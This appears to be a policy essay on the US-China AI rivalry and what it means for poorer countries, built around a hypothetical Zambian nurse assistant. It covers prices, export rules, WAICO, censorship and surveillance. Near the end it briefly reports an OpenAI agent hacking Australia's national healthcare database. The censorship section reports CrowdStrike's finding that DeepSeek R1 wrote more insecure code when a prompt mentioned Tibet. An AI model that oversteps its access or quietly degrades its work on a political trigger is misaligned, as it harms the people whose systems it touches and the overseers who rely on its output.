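Suppose the health ministry of Zambia, a country of about 21 million people, wants an AI assistant for nurses in its clinics. If 10,000 nurses each ask it 20 questions a day in English, Bemba or Nyanja, and each exchange uses 3,000 tokens, they would use about 219 billion tokens a year. The ministry would pay about $1.1 million a year at $5 per million tokens, or about $110,000 at $0.50. It also needs the assistant to keep working for years, however relations between the United States and China change.

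### Who uses Chinese models now

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that DeepSeek accounted for 56 per cent of AI use in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. Its share was 18 per cent in Ethiopia and 17 per cent in Zimbabwe, and Microsoft put DeepSeek use in Africa at two to four times the level in other regions. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and Microsoft thought partnerships with companies such as Huawei had also helped it spread in Africa. The estimates leave out other Chinese developers, and Microsoft sells competing products.

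Other measures cover developers rather than the public. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that Chinese open models had about 17 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, and American ones just under 16 per cent. Download counts don't measure how much a model is used, because one download can serve a million people or nobody. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, found in a 2025 study that Chinese open models handled about 13 per cent of its traffic over a year and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks. Its customers can switch models easily, so they probably care more about price than most firms do. All these figures predate the release of Kimi K3.

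Some users of Chinese models are in countries friendly to the United States. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after using American models for earlier versions. The German car maker BMW planned to put Qwen in cars it makes in China, according to Huxiu.

The analyst Alvin Graylin argued in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that for 98 per cent of customers, a difference of 1 or 2 per cent in knowledge isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more for. He is probably right about most of the nurses' questions, such as the dose of a common drug. The extra knowledge matters more for a rare disease, because the gap between models is widest on hard questions. The ministry could use a cheap model for routine questions and pay for a better one for difficult cases.

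### What Beijing and Washington offer

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars. He also promised to work with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). If 130 countries shared the places equally, each would get about 38. Xi later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform at the BRICS summit of large emerging economies in New Delhi (The Daily Jagran, 2026). The shared cloud could help Zambia more than the seminars, but only if someone pays for the chips it needs.

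China also founded an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a year after proposing it (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July. The agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The aims Xinhua lists include no limit on what developers may build.

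*World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, an article on the entertainment site Supercar Blondie, lists the organization's members. Ten are African, including Zambia, Kenya and South Africa. No EU country is on the list, and neither is India, which hosted the BRICS summit.

The United States is offering other countries AI products through the American AI Exports Program, which the Trump administration has renamed the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "super intelligence"). Groups of companies assemble packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, and American diplomats present them to foreign buyers as a "menu". Chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for government financing, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The Export-Import Bank, which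 finances American exports, started its own AI initiative in May, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes.

In November, the Commerce Department chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies, from 78 applications. *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, in the Free Press Journal, points out that selection gives them government support but not an export contract. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urges the administration to use the programme for economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

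A complete package is more than Zambia needs for one assistant. A second route would suit the ministry better. It opened to applicants on 30 November and lets companies propose a single deal without supplying all five layers.

Rich buyers can get much more. In *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce promised to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Two-thirds of them are for data centres that American companies will operate, and Qatar must accept American conditions on security and on who may use the chips.

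Washington is also tightening other countries' access to AI chips. Its November rule singled out Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and the commerce secretary cited a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would reach other buyers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The first three countries are on Supercar Blondie's list of WAICO members, but Singapore and Thailand aren't. Given this and the secretary's stated reason, the overlap doesn't show that Washington was punishing WAICO members.

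The strongest American models reach most countries late, if at all. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected companies, and OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of the model's hacking capabilities. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July US officials were undecided about how tightly to control access to frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open models at home, and how to get the world to adopt American AI.

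That month President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and his treasury secretary said the United States might impose sanctions over alleged intellectual property theft. Beijing called the threats "technological bullying", according to DW. The CNAS report that Huxiu translated recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, and that allies act together against the spread of Chinese models. If Washington sanctioned a Chinese developer, Zambia's banks might refuse to send it money, but the ministry could still run a model it had already downloaded.

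### The three outcomes compared

| | Lasting Chinese lead | Lasting American lead | Two close suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and price | Cheap today, but a secure leader might stop publishing weights | Older models widely sold; the best ones restricted or expensive | Low prices and many open models |
| Threat of being cut off | Pressure from Beijing in political disputes | American sanctions and chip licences | Smaller, because the other supplier can step in |
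| Political content and surveillance | More censored answers; continued sales of surveillance systems | Less censorship; some political pressure on American companies | Each government can choose, well or badly |
| Economic gains | Larger for countries that make or buy Chinese goods | Larger for countries that host American data centres | Probably largest overall |
| Exposure to catastrophe | Depends on Chinese developers' care | Depends on American developers' care | Greater if a close race makes both careless |

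In all three columns, economic gains depend on local conditions. If Zambia's clinics keep patients' records on paper, an AI assistant can explain a treatment but can't check whether it conflicts with a patient's other drugs.

### If China kept the lead

Chinese models are cheap and open partly because their developers are behind American companies. Publishing weights wins users who would otherwise choose a stronger American model. A Chinese company with a secure lead would have less to gain from publishing weights, and could charge more. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. So Zambia shouldn't assume that Chinese models would stay cheap and open if China became dominant.

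A Chinese model that the ministry has downloaded does little to make the country dependent on China, despite common warnings about Chinese models. Nobody in Beijing can switch it off, raise its price or read the nurses' questions. The ministry could adapt it to Bemba and keep it for as long as it liked. A service that runs on Alibaba's computers doesn't offer these protections.

A large model still costs money to run after it's downloaded. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. Just holding it in memory requires 18 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost roughly half a million dollars. The ministry would also need reliable electricity. In 2024 a drought cut output at the Kariba dam and left many Zambians without power for most of the day. A smaller model with 32 billion parameters would fit on one good graphics card, but would store less knowledge.

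A ministry running its own copy of a Chinese model would still depend partly on China for updates. At the recent pace of progress, a year-old copy will handle tasks only an eighth as long as the newest model can. An assistant for nurses could go without updates for a while, but a cyber defence team could not. Chinese staff training, cloud services and Huawei servers could tie the ministry to China more closely than the model itself, because switching suppliers would mean replacing equipment and retraining staff.

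China has put economic pressure on smaller countries before. In 2021 it blocked Lithuanian goods after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name. Zambia is more exposed, because China held about $4.1 billion of the $6.3 billion of government-to-government debt that Zambia agreed to restructure in 2023. Even so, Beijing would gain little by disabling an AI assistant for nurses. It might gain more by offering a government free computing before a United Nations vote.

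### Censorship in other languages and modified models

The nurses would rarely notice Chinese censorship, but pupils using the same model for history lessons might. The censorship seems to be weaker in languages other than Chinese. CAISI found far less of it in Kimi K2 Thinking's English answers than in its Chinese ones, and almost none in Spanish or Arabic. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test in Bemba.

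Developers can also train much of the censorship away. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) tested a version of R1 1776. It answered freely at full precision, but a compressed copy again refused, in line with the party's position. Poorer countries are the most likely to run compressed copies, which need fewer chips. They should therefore test the exact version they plan to use.

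Censorship may also have less obvious effects, such as making the code a model writes less secure. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike asked the downloadable R1 to write software and found security flaws in 19 per cent of its answers. When the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental result of training rather than sabotage. The company sells security products, so it has an interest in finding flaws, and it tested an early model. But a buyer can repeat the experiment with requests that mention its own country's political issues.

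### Surveillance exports

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries, while American companies supplied 32. He also found AI surveillance systems in about half of the world's advanced democracies. Many cities bought theirs to fight crime, and buying one doesn't make a country authoritarian.

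The more serious claim is that China's exports make governments more repressive. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues studied trade in facial recognition. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy it from China, especially in years of unrest. The researchers found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. The purchases from China coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions.

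The timing suggests that governments seek these tools when they feel threatened. It doesn't show that the tools caused the decline, because protests may lead a government both to buy cameras and to weaken the courts. Governments can also buy surveillance tools from other countries. The Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus phone spyware to many governments, including Mexico's.

In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped Zambian officials get into the phones and Facebook pages of opposition bloggers. Huawei denied it, and the newspaper found no evidence that Beijing had ordered the spying. If the report is accurate, the officials already wanted to spy on the bloggers and Huawei employees provided the skill, so Chinese exports probably do make repression easier, mainly where a government already wants it. The health assistant could also make repression easier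 if the police could search nurses' questions about patients. A law that stopped the police from searching those questions would protect patients whichever country had built the model.

### If the United States kept the lead

A lasting American lead would give Zambia good models, but perhaps not the best ones or the lowest prices. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that a proposal to the programme generally has a stronger case if American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. Without a serious Chinese alternative, Washington would therefore have less reason to help a poor country with a small budget.

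American suppliers can also cut customers off for political reasons. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court as a whole, but the court later decided to replace its Microsoft software. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European sanctions, although Nayara had paid for its software and had broken no Indian law. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara sued.

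Washington keeps some legal control over chips after they are exported. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre may need American permission to start giving Chinese companies large amounts of computing power on chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The same rule formally cancelled a Biden-era plan that would have limited most countries to about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. A government planning a ten-year project has therefore seen the terms change twice in under two years.

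The new rule also favours American operators, which can avoid the licences that local cloud companies need. An adviser quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* said the rule would hurt telecom companies, research institutes and government AI projects that want to own their chips, and would have less effect on those that rent from an American company. The rule therefore makes it harder for a country to reduce its dependence by building its own data centre.

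The immediate economic cost looks modest. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports an estimate by the Malaysian bank CIMB that growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in the worst case, in which disruption lasts six months and a quarter of construction is postponed. Malaysia's economy had just grown by 5.5 per cent in a year. Its second finance minister said "we will comply" with the rules, which suggests that even a country with many data centres has little power to refuse.

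Supporters of an American lead can still make a good case to third countries. American models repeat less government propaganda than Chinese ones, and American companies can challenge their government in court or refuse its requests, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. The best American developers also score somewhat higher on safety. President Trump does put pressure on the political content of American models, and in July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to buy only models free of what he called ideological bias. That order is much milder than Chinese censorship because companies can still sell other models to everyone else.

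For Zambia, an American lead would probably be safer for free speech and perhaps for avoiding a catastrophe, but not for keeping the assistant running. The United States has already withdrawn support once, in 2025, when it cut about $50 million a year in health aid to Zambia over the theft of donated medicines. Its complaint was legitimate, but patients who had stolen nothing lost support.

### If neither kept the lead

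If the two suppliers' models were similarly capable, the ministry could ask both for offers and reject a bad one. It could write a few hundred questions that nurses typically ask, in three languages, have local doctors mark the models' answers, and repeat the test whenever a new model came out. If its software could send questions to either model, switching would take days rather than years. It could also keep a small downloaded model as a backup in case the internet failed or a supplier withdrew.

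This outcome is probably the best for prices and independence, though the US and China don't always tolerate a customer who buys from both. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Either government could make similar demands of Zambia's hospitals and telephone networks.

Close competition could also make a catastrophe more likely, as in the racing model described earlier. Other countries gain as customers when suppliers compete on price and usefulness, but they are put at risk if that competition leads suppliers to skip safety tests. A safety rule that bound both suppliers would reduce this risk while preserving most of the benefits.

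### What middle powers can do

Middle powers such as India, France, South Korea and Brazil have more influence than Zambia but far less than the United States or China. Buying from both sides is their cheapest option, and they have a better chance than Zambia of resisting demands to buy from only one. But a country that only buys can't get a model that both suppliers withhold. It would still have to wait for the strongest cyber tools while American companies used them to repair their own systems.

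Some countries are building their own models. Swiss universities released Apertus, an open model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, in September 2025. India launched a national programme in 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion), according to The Daily Jagran. Money is the obvious problem, since America's largest technology companies spend as much as India's budget in about 14 hours at the rate Goldman Sachs projected for 2026. A national model can be excellent for local languages and sensitive records without coming near the most advanced models, so governments should judge it by whether people use it rather than by how it ranks against other models.

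Other countries could pool their resources to narrow the gap. According to Epoch AI, countries other than the United States and China have about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but American companies control much of that, and the rest belongs to dozens of governments and firms with different plans. Pooling can work, but it can take a long time. European countries founded Airbus in 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers, and it didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Countries that pool AI resources might argue for years over where to put a data centre, and the chips chosen for it could become obsolete in the meantime.

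The fourth option is to press both leaders to accept shared safety rules. Middle powers have some leverage. The chip industry depends on the Netherlands' ASML, Taiwan's TSMC and the two South Korean companies that make most of the high-bandwidth memory. The EU can also make safety a condition of selling to its 450 million people. Together these governments could demand, for example, that outside experts test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before its developer deploys it.

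Other countries would have difficulty imposing conditions on AI developers. Trump rejected "globalist regulation" at the APEC summit, and the United States could retaliate if the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea, which rely on its military protection, withheld parts. Companies could also leave a strict market and keep training at home, so a condition on sales would do little to prevent an accident inside a laboratory. Still, a shared test that delayed a developer by two weeks would hurt it much less than leaving Europe, so most would probably accept it.

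### Risk without a vote

A government that counts only its own people's deaths when deciding how much risk to take will accept more than the rest of the world would want. About one in 24 people is American. Suppose racing would bring the United States a fixed gain and a small chance of a disaster that killed the same share of people in every country. An American government that ignored foreign deaths would accept up to 24 times as much risk as one that counted them all. For a Chinese government facing the same choice, the limit would be about six times as much.

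Other countries also have less reason to care who wins, though their interests differ. In the earlier invented example of when racing is worth the risk, if Zambia considered a Chinese lead nine-tenths as good as an American one, restraint would be worth 0.91 to it and racing only 0.83, because racing carries a higher risk of catastrophe. Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, might consider a Chinese lead less than half as good as an American one and prefer racing.

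Other countries would share some of the gains from faster progress, and poor countries may need those gains most. Suppose an AI assistant for nurses would save 2,000 lives a year in Zambia, and safety rules delayed it by two years. About 4,000 people would die who could have been saved. But if the rules also lowered the chance of a disaster that killed all 21 million Zambians by more than 0.02 percentage points, they would, on average, prevent more deaths than they caused. Zambia could reasonably want cheap AI quickly and still object to a race, especially since an assistant built on today's models wouldn't need to wait for new frontier models.

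People abroad have few ways to act on that objection. A Zambian can't vote for California's legislators or for Congress, and has no more say in Beijing. Suing a foreign developer after a disaster would be slow, and damages would help little if the harm were permanent. Smaller accidents have already crossed borders. An OpenAI agent hacked Australia's national healthcare database, and Australians had no say in whether OpenAI ran it.

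Poorer countries are more exposed to some of these dangers. By the time criminals can download a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, large American companies will have had months to fix their software. A Zambian bank with old equipment and two security staff may need longer than that to install the fixes once they are available. Restricting the strongest models protects such a bank only until someone publishes an equivalent, unless defenders in poorer countries also get early access.

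When WAICO was founded, the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". A seat gives a country a chance to be heard, but no power to stop a dangerous project. Nuclear testing is a partly encouraging precedent. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific poisoned Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Within weeks India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to tests, and protests spread around the world. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. France and China did not sign, and China carried out its last atmospheric test in 1980.
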